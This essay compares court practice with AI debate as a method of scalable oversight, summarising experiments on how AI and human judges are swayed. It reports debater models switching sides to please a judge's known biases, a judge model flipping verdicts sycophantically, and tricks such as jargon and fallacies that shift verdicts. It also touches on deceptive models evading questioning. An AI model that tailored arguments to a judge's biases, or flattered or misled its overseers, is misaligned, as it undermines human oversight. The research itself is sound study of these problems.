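Written reasons should help because an argument that impressed a judge in the courtroom may seem weak when she has to explain her decision in writing. They also let outsiders check whether she answered the losing side's best point. But a strong advocate supplies much of the material for those reasons, as Marshall's borrowing from counsel in *McCulloch* illustrates. A judge's reasons might also omit the effect a good speaker had on her, perhaps because she is unaware of it, just as the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment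 did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics in their reasons.

An appeal brings in new judges and sometimes new lawyers, who may see what the first ones missed. The Canadian judge who thought earlier courts had already defined the issues was describing this benefit. The main weakness of appeals is that the courts hearing them usually refuse to consider arguments that a party failed to raise at trial. A weak lawyer's omission can therefore persist through every appeal, unless it was bad enough to fail the *Strickland* test. Appeals also cost money, so the side with more resources can use them more often.

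### Whether a helpful judge is still neutral

The U.S. Supreme Court limited how much judges can help a party in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant in California, charged clients to apply for a route to legal residence that she knew had closed. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people, for financial gain, to stay in the country illegally. Her lawyers argued that the law did not cover what she had done, and that if it did, it violated her own rights to free speech and to petition the government.

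The appeals court thought of a more ambitious argument, that the law was so broad it threatened the free speech of many other people, such as a lawyer or relative who advises an immigrant to stay. It invited three outside organisations to address this argument. Her own lawyers could respond, but they got only ten minutes at the new hearing, while the organisations got twenty. The court then struck down the law as too broad.

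The justices unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, quoting another judge, wrote that courts should not "sally forth each day looking for wrongs to right". She also wrote that judges may go somewhat beyond the parties' arguments, and she listed cases in which the Supreme Court had asked for extra briefs or appointed an amicus. But she thought the appeals court had taken over the case of a woman who already had competent lawyers.

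A judge's help raises concerns beyond neutrality. A judge who proposes a winning argument may become attached to it, as advocates do, and judge it less strictly than one she heard from somebody else. The opponent then has to argue against the person who will decide the case. Judges who help only when they feel like it may also favor the side they like, and that prejudice is much harder to see in a helpful question than in a ruling.

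The reply is that a judge's passivity helps one side more than the other. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that the more a court leaves to the parties, the more it favours the richer, more experienced and better organised party. The lotteries that assigned lawyers support at least part of this, since similar defendants got very different results depending on the lawyer they drew. The strong advocate in the worked example of unequal skill also gained from a judge who treated both sides' silence alike.

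Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different kinds of help. A judge who restates what an unrepresented claimant was trying to say, or tells both sides about a ruling they have missed, is mostly making up for a lack of skill. Ginsburg allows for some of this in her opinion, and notes that judges who depart from party presentation in criminal cases have usually done so to protect people without lawyers. But a judge who replaces a competent lawyer's argument with her own may be introducing a point that the lawyer had good reason to leave out.

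The hardest cases involve people who aren't in court. Sineneng-Smith was entitled to run her own defence, but the argument that the appeals court added was mostly about protecting other people, who had no say in what her lawyers raised. Those people had to wait until another defendant, Helaman Hansen, raised it. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), after both sides had argued the point in full, the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and upheld it by 7–2.

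## Experiments with AI advocates on hard legal and moral questions

Two studies have run the swapped-sides test with AI advocates on disputes that have no agreed answer. One used appeals that divided the judges, and the other used moral dilemmas and similar questions. Newer models have replaced nearly all the models researchers have tested as advocates and judges, so the patterns matter more than the exact figures.

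### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the U.S. federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case. Four other models then acted as advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, for a total of 1,200. For half of the arguments, the advocate received only the facts and the central legal question. For the other half, it also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

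The judges were also AI models, in 20 configurations. They ranged from large commercial models to small ones that anyone can download, and most came in two versions, one of which did more step-by-step reasoning before answering. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It then had to decide the case as a court in that country would. The judges gave about 24,000 verdicts.

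The advocates could not see or reply to each other's arguments, so the judge's task was more like reading two short briefs than following an AI debate. Suttle and Lillis also chose the cases because they were hard, not because they were about values, and appeal judges can disagree about what a statute's wording means as easily as about how much weight to give a right.

### The persuadability score

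For one pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won and n is the number of trials in which they met. If two advocates meet 100 times and the stronger wins 75 of the trials, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. That is the distance between a 75% win rate and 50%. The highest possible score is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

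A second score covers the whole group of advocates. Suppose four advocates form six pairs, each pair meets 100 times, and the gaps in wins are 50, 30, 20, 10, 6 and 4. The gaps add up to 120, and dividing by twice the 600 trials gives a score of 0.10, which means the stronger advocate in each pair won 60% of the time on average.

Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, luck alone pushes the score above zero. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge who paid no attention to the advocates would score about 0.04. All 20 judges scored significantly higher than luck would explain, with group scores from 0.08 to 0.20. These scores mean that the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

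The largest commercial models were among the harder judges to sway. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge, the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time on average, and 66% to 79% in the most unequal pairing. But the lowest group score came from GPT-5-nano, a very small model, doing almost no reasoning. This was surprising because earlier studies had found small models easier to persuade.

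### Firm judges and confused ones

A judge can get a low score because it formed its own view of the case and stuck to it, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. In the second case, its verdicts are close to guesses, so neither advocate gains an advantage. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to distinguish between these explanations.

The first test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the second, the judge decided a case without hearing any argument, then again after reading GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. The table compares seven of the judges. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before these later tests, so the last two figures in its row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

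| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most unequal pairing | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts that changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

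GPT-5.1 and Mistral Small judged differently, although they look equally persuadable in the first column. GPT-5.1 seldom changed its verdict when it heard only the other side. Mistral Small usually did, and in the reversal test it ruled for the second party about 65% of the time, whichever party that was. GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts when the order changed, roughly the rate expected from tossing a coin. A single advocate could easily persuade it, so its low score with two advocates probably means it found both convincing.

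DeepSeek 3.1 had a different weakness, in that it seems to have identified the stronger advocate and sided with it nearly every time. Its verdicts were about as stable as GPT-5.1's when the order changed, so it was not guessing.

Some of the changes in the order test are noise, because a model may give different verdicts when it reads the same prompt twice. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common verdict in 92% of trials, which implies that two readings would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time. Its 11% rate of change in the order test is therefore no evidence that order mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common verdict 97% of the time, so two readings should disagree in at most 6% of cases. Its 18% rate of change suggests that order had an effect, unless reading arguments makes its verdicts noisier in general.

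In a second version of the one-sided test, the judge saw its own earlier verdict before the opposing argument. This made GPT-5.1 slightly less likely to change its verdict, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of these trials, up from 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with whatever the user seems to want. When one person objects to a model's answer, the model can infer what that person wants. With two opposing advocates, there is no single user to please, which may be one of the more useful effects of adding a second advocate.

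### Better points or better prose

A stronger advocate might win by finding a point that the other side missed or by presenting the same points more attractively, but only the first helps the judge. If new points explained most of the advantage, the weaker advocate should have caught up when Suttle and Lillis showed both advocates the arguments from the real case. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a significant amount.

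They also had GPT-4o argue against a copy of itself, where only one copy had seen the real arguments, and repeated this with GPT-5.1. The informed copy won more often with all four judges, but its win rate ranged only from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as expected if the weaker advocate had more to learn. The content of the arguments therefore mattered, but if seeing experienced lawyers' arguments helped so little, most of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 must have had another source, perhaps better prose or a better sense of how the arguments applied to the facts.

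Suttle and Lillis also found that judges were less persuadable on the Irish cases than on the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more American law, which would give a strong advocate more material to use in the American cases. But there were only five cases from each country, so the cases themselves might explain the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the arguments by type, though in a test sample its choice of main argument matched the human choice only half the time. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main theme in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others. Text-based submissions may have won more often because advocates turn to a law's purpose when its text is against them. If the preference for text is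 real, it resembles the one Waldron complained about in human courts. It would mean that an advocate has a better chance of winning by arguing about a law's wording than by arguing about what the law is for and whether that purpose justifies its drawbacks.

Suttle and Lillis then asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, while random choices would have matched on about 90. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges had. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

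Two recent graduates are a small and inexperienced sample of legal experts, but the result still weakens the hope that experts who disagree about the right outcome might agree about which arguments are good. It is also unclear whether the AI judges were responding to a real weakness in GPT-4o's arguments or to something a lawyer would rightly ignore.

### Debates on moral questions

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions about values or contested opinions. Most were moral dilemmas, but some were broader, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

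Carro and colleagues first set out to find what the debaters themselves believed. Each model answered every question five times, and then answered reworded versions. The researchers dropped a question if rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145. This filter makes it more reasonable to speak of the models' beliefs, but it probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas.

Next, the researchers gave a model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own belief, and the model chose which side to defend. In one case, the model put duty above retribution, so the researchers described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely departed from their own beliefs when they got no description.

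Having an opponent did not reliably reduce side-switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, where nobody argued against them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. If both debaters were free to choose, as in the original proposal for AI debate, both might pick the side they expect the judge to like, leaving the other side without an advocate. Carro and colleagues avoided this by assigning the second debater the opposite side.

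Claude 3.5 Haiku never played the characters in the descriptions and had instructions to stay objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to please a judge, but not whether they succeed.

When debaters took turns, the second speaker's advantage was significant in five of the six pairings. The debaters also won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

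A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs, since it was another commercial model, probably with similar training. Carro and colleagues did not measure its views. If it did share them, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. This would help explain an odd result from a separate test, in which GPT-5-chat compared single arguments outside the debates. It rated the arguments that models made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, although these had lost more often in the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that, as in people, arguing for something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments.

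### Swayed and anchored at the same time

In the debates where both sides spoke at once, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters, sides and speaking orders. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favored the same answer. Random verdicts would average about 58%, because one answer usually comes out slightly ahead over 24 verdicts. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Yet o3 won more than 70% of its debates, so the debater's identity must also have mattered a good deal.

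A small example shows how these results are compatible. Suppose a strong and a weak advocate argue each of ten questions twice, swapping sides the second time. The judge has a firm view on six of the questions and rules for the same side both times. She has no firm view on the other four and rules for the strong advocate both times.

| | Hearings | Strong advocate wins | Judge rules for her usual side |
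|---|---|---|---|
| Six questions with a firm view | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Four questions without one | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| All ten | 20 | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) |

The judge is completely anchored on six questions and completely swayed on four. The averages of 70% and 80% hide this.

Suttle and Lillis also found that both the case and the advocate affected the outcome. As judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference for one party in 12 or 13 of the 15 appeals, whoever argued for it, yet the stronger advocate won about three-quarters of the trials in the most unequal pairing. A good advocate can still often win despite such a preference, because a judge who favours one side 75% of the time rules for the other in a quarter of trials.

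It is therefore more useful to know which questions a judge can be persuaded on than how persuadable it is on average. A fixed answer may be a good sign when the dilemma is easy, such as whether to kill somebody for convenience. On a question that divides thoughtful people, a fixed answer may come from a prejudice that no advocate can change. Neither study can tell these cases apart, because nobody has an independent ranking of the questions by how settled their answers ought to be.

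In both studies, hearing only one side swayed some judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer 77.7% of the time in consultancy, less often than in debate. Many of the judges in the appeals experiment also gave way to a single advocate. The large commercial models mostly did not, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did after seeing its own earlier verdict.

### Debates with a known answer

Most evidence that AI debate helps a judge comes from questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with access to scientific sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after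 consultancies.

The largest difference was that people with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancies but 9% of debates. Sceptics also did slightly better after debates, but the difference was not significant. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges instructed to adopt human-like backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5%.

A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a sharper contrast between people and AI judges. It had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known facts in science and technology. Roughly half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while in consultancy it went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower, and with only 80 to 90 people in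 each group, chance could explain the gap between the final scores, so the improvement within the debate group is better evidence.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Among judges given no belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though not significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also wrote a true or false belief into some judges' instructions. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to reinforce that belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among those with a true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with a false one. Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, raising its accuracy from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief.

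Combining several judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When groups of human judges voted after a debate, with more weight given to more confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the question before voting added almost nothing. AI judges who discussed a question often just followed the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time but a wrong one only 9% of the time. Panels of different models did better, with minority judges giving up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time, though their instructions also assigned them varied backgrounds.

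*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic clearly helped in three of five combinations of models: Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 by Opus 4.5. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

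### Replacing the contest with discussion

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together instead of competing, drawing on human mediation. Two models that disagreed looked for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, either could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge made the final decision at the end. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. On difficult exam questions, judges were right 62% of the time after this process and 49% after debates in which neither side could concede.

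The judge contributed very little to this result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. In more than a third of cases, they agreed on a wrong answer. A judge who ignored the discussion and always trusted the stronger model of each pair would have been right about 65% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also found that the advantage over debate disappeared or slightly reversed with stronger judges.

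A similar problem appeared in *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested group discussion on questions about Japanese statutes. One question was whether a guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities that an adult under guardianship made without the guardian's consent. Several copies of a model played different experts, discussed the question, and then voted or sought consensus. There was no separate judge, and no copy had to defend a fixed side.

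When copies of Qwen3-30B discussed questions until they reached consensus, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 72% to 65% because the copies confirmed each other's mistakes. In tests with Qwen3-8B, adding participants helped a little, but adding rounds made the answers worse.

Looking for the crux could help in a dispute about values. Two models discussing assisted suicide might find that they agree about how safeguards have worked abroad and differ only about how much risk is tolerable. But if they then agreed about that too, a judge could not tell whether one had been persuaded or had merely given in, and she might never hear the argument that was dropped.

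### Why these gains may not carry over

Rahman and colleagues knew which answers were correct, so they could say that debate protected people from harmful changes of mind. If a judge moves from protecting the vulnerable to favouring self-determination after a debate on assisted suicide, an experimenter can record that she changed her mind but not whether her new view is better. The same problem applies to the finding that debate hardened false beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4. If this happened on a moral question, an experimenter would see only that the judge had become more consistent, and might count that as a success.

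The benefit of debate also depends on the judge having something to check. Elasky and colleagues needed a critic that was better than the judge at recognising right answers, and a judge that could verify what it was told, for instance by working through an example that made a program fail. They did not test their result in fields where answers are hard to verify. On a question of value, a judge could check whether an argument has the awkward implications a critic points out, but not whether autonomy should outweigh the risk.

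The gains should carry over better to the factual parts of a value dispute, such as the safety record of a foreign law. So a debate might improve the judge's understanding of the facts while making her more easily swayed by a skilful argument about how much those facts should matter. None of these experiments measured both effects in the same debate.

### Value choices made before anyone argues

The way an AI judge reads the law can also settle part of a value question before the judge hears an advocate. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) tested two models on the Third Amendment, which stops the American government from quartering soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked whether it would also stop a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because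 the amendment's broader purpose is to protect homes from the government. Human judges also disagree over whether to follow wording or purpose, but a judge who consulted only one of these models might not realise that the model had made that choice.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the law professors Coan and Surden tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the questions in two recent U.S. Supreme Court cases, about abortion and race-conscious university admissions. When the instructions named no method of interpretation, both models followed the precedents of the time and so upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. Both models reversed themselves on both questions when a short instruction told them to follow the Constitution's original public meaning.

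On abortion, both models followed the precedent again when given a longer description of the same method. This description emphasized that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. Whoever wrote the instructions had therefore largely decided the case. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment," meaning that using AI moves the value judgment to another stage of the process without removing it.

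They also gave each model standard arguments against its answer and asked it to reconsider. Both models reversed themselves every time. They acknowledge that this was a small demonstration, and the models heard only one side's objections after giving an answer. This setup closely resembles the one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict most often in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. Two opposing advocates might have swayed the models much less, though they could not have undone the instruction about how to read the constitution.

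An AI judge may also weigh different factors than a human judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to American federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, whereas the human judges had done the opposite. Ignoring the defendant's character was correct in that appeal, but it can be harder to say what is irrelevant in a rights case. For example, an account of how a particular woman is dying might bias a judge, or it might be the best evidence of what the law requires her to endure.

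## Which court practices could help referee AI debates on ethics

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that designers of AI debates borrow from the law of evidence, because courts have long experience of high-stakes arguments in which a human decides who is right. American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default but make many exceptions, mostly for material that tends to mislead people. A judge may exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, unfairly prejudicing it or wasting its time substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Narrower rules limit the use of a person's bad character, statements made out of court and a witness's religious beliefs. Developers could train AI debaters to avoid the corresponding kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove them before the judge reads the debate.

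A commenter questioned whether these rules had evolved towards finding the truth, since they might serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that truth is their stated aim, and that the law mostly pursues its other aims elsewhere, for instance through time limits on lawsuits. The rule that protects what clients tell their lawyers is one exception. But a rule meant to help find the truth can still rest on a wrong guess about jurors, and a court can't test that guess by rerunning a trial without the rule. The rules also mostly govern proof of facts, so they offer little guidance on which moral arguments a judge should not hear.

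*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a forum post summarising a conversation with John Wentworth, compares debate to an efficient market in lollipops. If buyers expect three times the pleasure they will get, competition still brings the price down to the cost of production, but people buy too many lollipops. Similarly, competition makes each debater offer the most persuasive argument, so if the judge is biased, able debaters will exploit every gap between what is true and what persuades her. A commenter replied that any method of forming beliefs depends on its starting assumptions. That is true, but most methods don't reward a capable system for finding the weak assumptions. On a moral question, the gap would be between what persuades the judge during the debate and what she would still endorse after thinking it over.

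### How AI debate differs from a trial

Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model as debaters in their 2026 experiments. Such copies are about equally skilled, but they may overlook the same things. Debaters can swap sides, and they can repeat a case hundreds of times at little cost if the judge is an AI model that starts afresh each time. Human judges remember the last hearing, so each repeat needs new judges.

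Lawyers and judges have similar training, but AI debaters may become far more capable than their judges. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. Practices that depend on the judge spotting a trick will therefore probably become less effective over time. Comparing many runs of the same case may remain more effective.

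Verdicts in AI debates may also be used to train the debaters. A mistaken court ruling harms the parties and may mislead later courts, while a mistaken verdict in training teaches the debaters to repeat whatever won. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many debates, but the debaters can learn to exploit a consistent one. A judge with a slight but constant preference for long answers could therefore do more damage than one who often makes random mistakes.

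Finally, ethics has no binding text or precedent to limit the possible answers, so a debater can invoke any principle. It also has no appeal court to correct the judge.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system honest enough to do safety research. One requirement is that the human judges' systematic errors stay within some limit, though random errors are acceptable. Any AI model that stands in for the judges must imitate them with similarly limited error. Developers could check this in trial debates by comparing verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics and by looking for familiar biases in other fields. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the limit should be, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure.

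They also restrict their argument to technical research, where they expect less systematic bias, and exclude questions that involve value judgments, so even this argument for debate doesn't extend to ethics. One could extend it by treating verdicts that a judge would reject on reflection as errors, but nobody has measured how common such verdicts are.

### One moral question, argued from both sides

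Suppose a dying patient asks his doctor how long he has to live. Position X is that she must tell him the truth, and position Y is that she may tell him a kind lie. A stronger and a weaker AI model debate the question 400 times before the same AI judge, alternating which one speaks first. Each model defends X in 200 of the debates. X wins 140 times (70%) when the stronger model defends it and 100 times (50%) when the weaker one does.

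X's average is therefore 60%, with the difference in skill balanced out. Changing the advocate moves X's chance of winning by 20 points, or 10 points either side of the average. The stronger model won 140 runs for X and 100 for Y. That is 240 of 400, so the judge's persuadability on Suttle and Lillis's measure is 0.10. The stronger model and side X both won 60% by coincidence. If X had won 80% of its runs with the stronger model and 60% with the weaker one, its average would have been 70%, but the stronger model would still have won 60%. With this many runs, luck could plausibly shift X's average by about 5 points and the 20-point gap by about 9.

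When nobody will defend a position, courts have to appoint counsel for it. In an AI debate, having the debaters swap sides gives every position an advocate, and it also measures how much the advocate affects the outcome. The method requires twice as many runs and has had little testing. Suttle and Lillis used a version of it on 15 hard legal cases and describe their measure as new.

The experimenters can't tell from X's 60% alone whether the arguments favour honesty. They also need to know how often the judge chooses X when it reads the question without any arguments. The table compares this judge with two others that heard the same kind of debate. All the figures are invented.

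| Judge | Chooses X with no arguments | X wins, stronger model for X | X wins, weaker model for X | X's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 65% | 45% | 55% |

The first judge chose X 60% of the time before the debates and, on average, 60% of the time after them. The advocates changed its verdicts in both directions, but the average may only reflect its prior view. The advocates had the same effect on the second judge, but it leans against X, so with only one judge, the winner would depend on which judge it was.

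Only the third judge moved on average, from 30% to 55%, and even that doesn't prove the arguments for X were better. X may be easier to defend in a short speech. Both models may also believe in honesty and therefore argue for it more effectively. Carro and colleagues found in their earlier study of moral questions that debaters won more often when defending their own beliefs. Having two copies of one model swap sides would not reveal this effect, because the copies are identical. The first judge may have had good reasons for its view from the start, so its steadiness doesn't show that it was wrong.

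*Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human debate judges with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to distinguish two things separately from any general leaning towards one answer. On a moral question, experimenters could plant the same logical error in arguments for X and in arguments for Y. A judge who catches most of the errors on both sides is discerning, while one who catches them only in arguments for Y probably leans towards X. The experimenters would need to know where they put the errors, but not which answer is right.

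The distinction matters a lot if the verdicts train the debaters. Debaters that choose their own sides would learn from the first judge to defend X, whatever its merits. A developer could correct for this by giving more credit for winning on the less favoured side. But that would reward skilful argument without teaching a model which answer to give, and debate was originally proposed as a way to get trustworthy answers.

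### Bringing out what a debater would leave out

A referee could require each debater to state the best argument against its own side. This would help when the opponent is weak or has missed a point. Lawyers have a similar duty in court, but it covers only binding rulings. Ethics has no binding rulings, so the debater's duty would be vaguer. Unlike a court, the referee can ask a fresh copy of the debater to argue the other side in private, then check whether the debater disclosed an argument as strong as the copy's. This takes an extra run, and somebody still has to decide which argument is best.

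Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something close to this on questions with known answers. They had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, with help from an AI model that scored 75% on its own. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer than the others did, and they did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

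In a second experiment, 106 people read an AI model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, they became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people counted anything that supported part of the answer as support for its conclusion.

A debate judge should hear both sides before learning which answer the AI system favours, and preferably never learn it. That is difficult on moral questions if the judge can guess, for example, how a widely used model would answer a question about lying to patients.

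A disclosure rule may not help if both debaters ignore a consideration, but a third participant with no side to defend might. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) gives similar roles to four AI "parrots" that question a model playing a legal expert. One challenges definitions, one attacks arguments, one suggests overlooked perspectives and one looks for faulty logic. In the doctor's case, a third participant could mention the patient's family, who would have to keep up the lie, or other patients, who might stop believing good news.

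The main risk is that the judge may trust this voice too much because it sounds impartial. A third copy of the debaters' model would probably miss the same things they do, and nobody knows how to reward it for being right when there is no agreed answer to check against. A sensible compromise would be to let it raise considerations but not weigh them, and to let both debaters reply. The parrots illustrate the role, but they assist a single reasoner with legal questions, so they don't test how it would work in a moral debate.

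### Questions from the judge

A judge who asks questions can stop debaters from avoiding cases that weaken their position. She might ask Y's defender whether the doctor may also lie to a patient who has to decide about surgery. But her questions may reveal which side she favors, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study often changed sides to suit a judge whose outlook they knew.

Recchia and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well questioning works. In 72 conversations in the first experiment, a person answered correctly although the model had originally chosen the wrong answer. In 40 of these, the person had drawn out contradictory information, pieced together the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model competent at deception would not contradict itself so readily. In the second experiment, half of the participants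 also received a list of AI-written questions to research. The list did not make them more accurate, and experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

AI models can also ask the questions aloud. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a model plays a particular U.S. Supreme Court justice and challenges the advocates on even small logical errors. This helps lawyers practise, but it isn't meant to improve verdicts.

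A referee of AI debates can also ask separate copies of one model the same question, with some arguing for X and some for Y. If the copies defending honesty answer that patients nearly always cope with bad news, and the copies defending the lie answer that they seldom do, the referee knows not to rely on either answer. None of these experiments tried this on moral questions, but it takes only a few extra runs and doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

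### Keeping misleading material out

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that presentation sways people who judge AI debates. In the study, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. Two AI debaters used the same facts to accuse different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to anchor the reader on an early claim, include fallacious reasoning, use more jargon or run longer.

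Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used the trick, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. (Like the 10 points in the doctor's case, this is half the difference between the results when one side used the tricks and when the other did.) Estimates for each trick ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each one to confirm its effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably shift verdicts less. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon.

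Tricks of style are easy to exclude. A word limit prevents one side from winning by length, and a mediator can replace jargon without taking a position on whether it is acceptable for doctors to lie. False statements of fact are also fairly easy to exclude when someone can check them.

Excluding the content of a moral argument is riskier. Buhl and colleagues suggest that debaters could block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a precise version. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues that it is false, and the debate refers smaller questions to human judges. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some of these questions, and he may replace the humans' answer to any question x for which R(x) = 1. The rule may mark only a small share ε of questions, which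 in symbols is

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives any set of human errors of that size.

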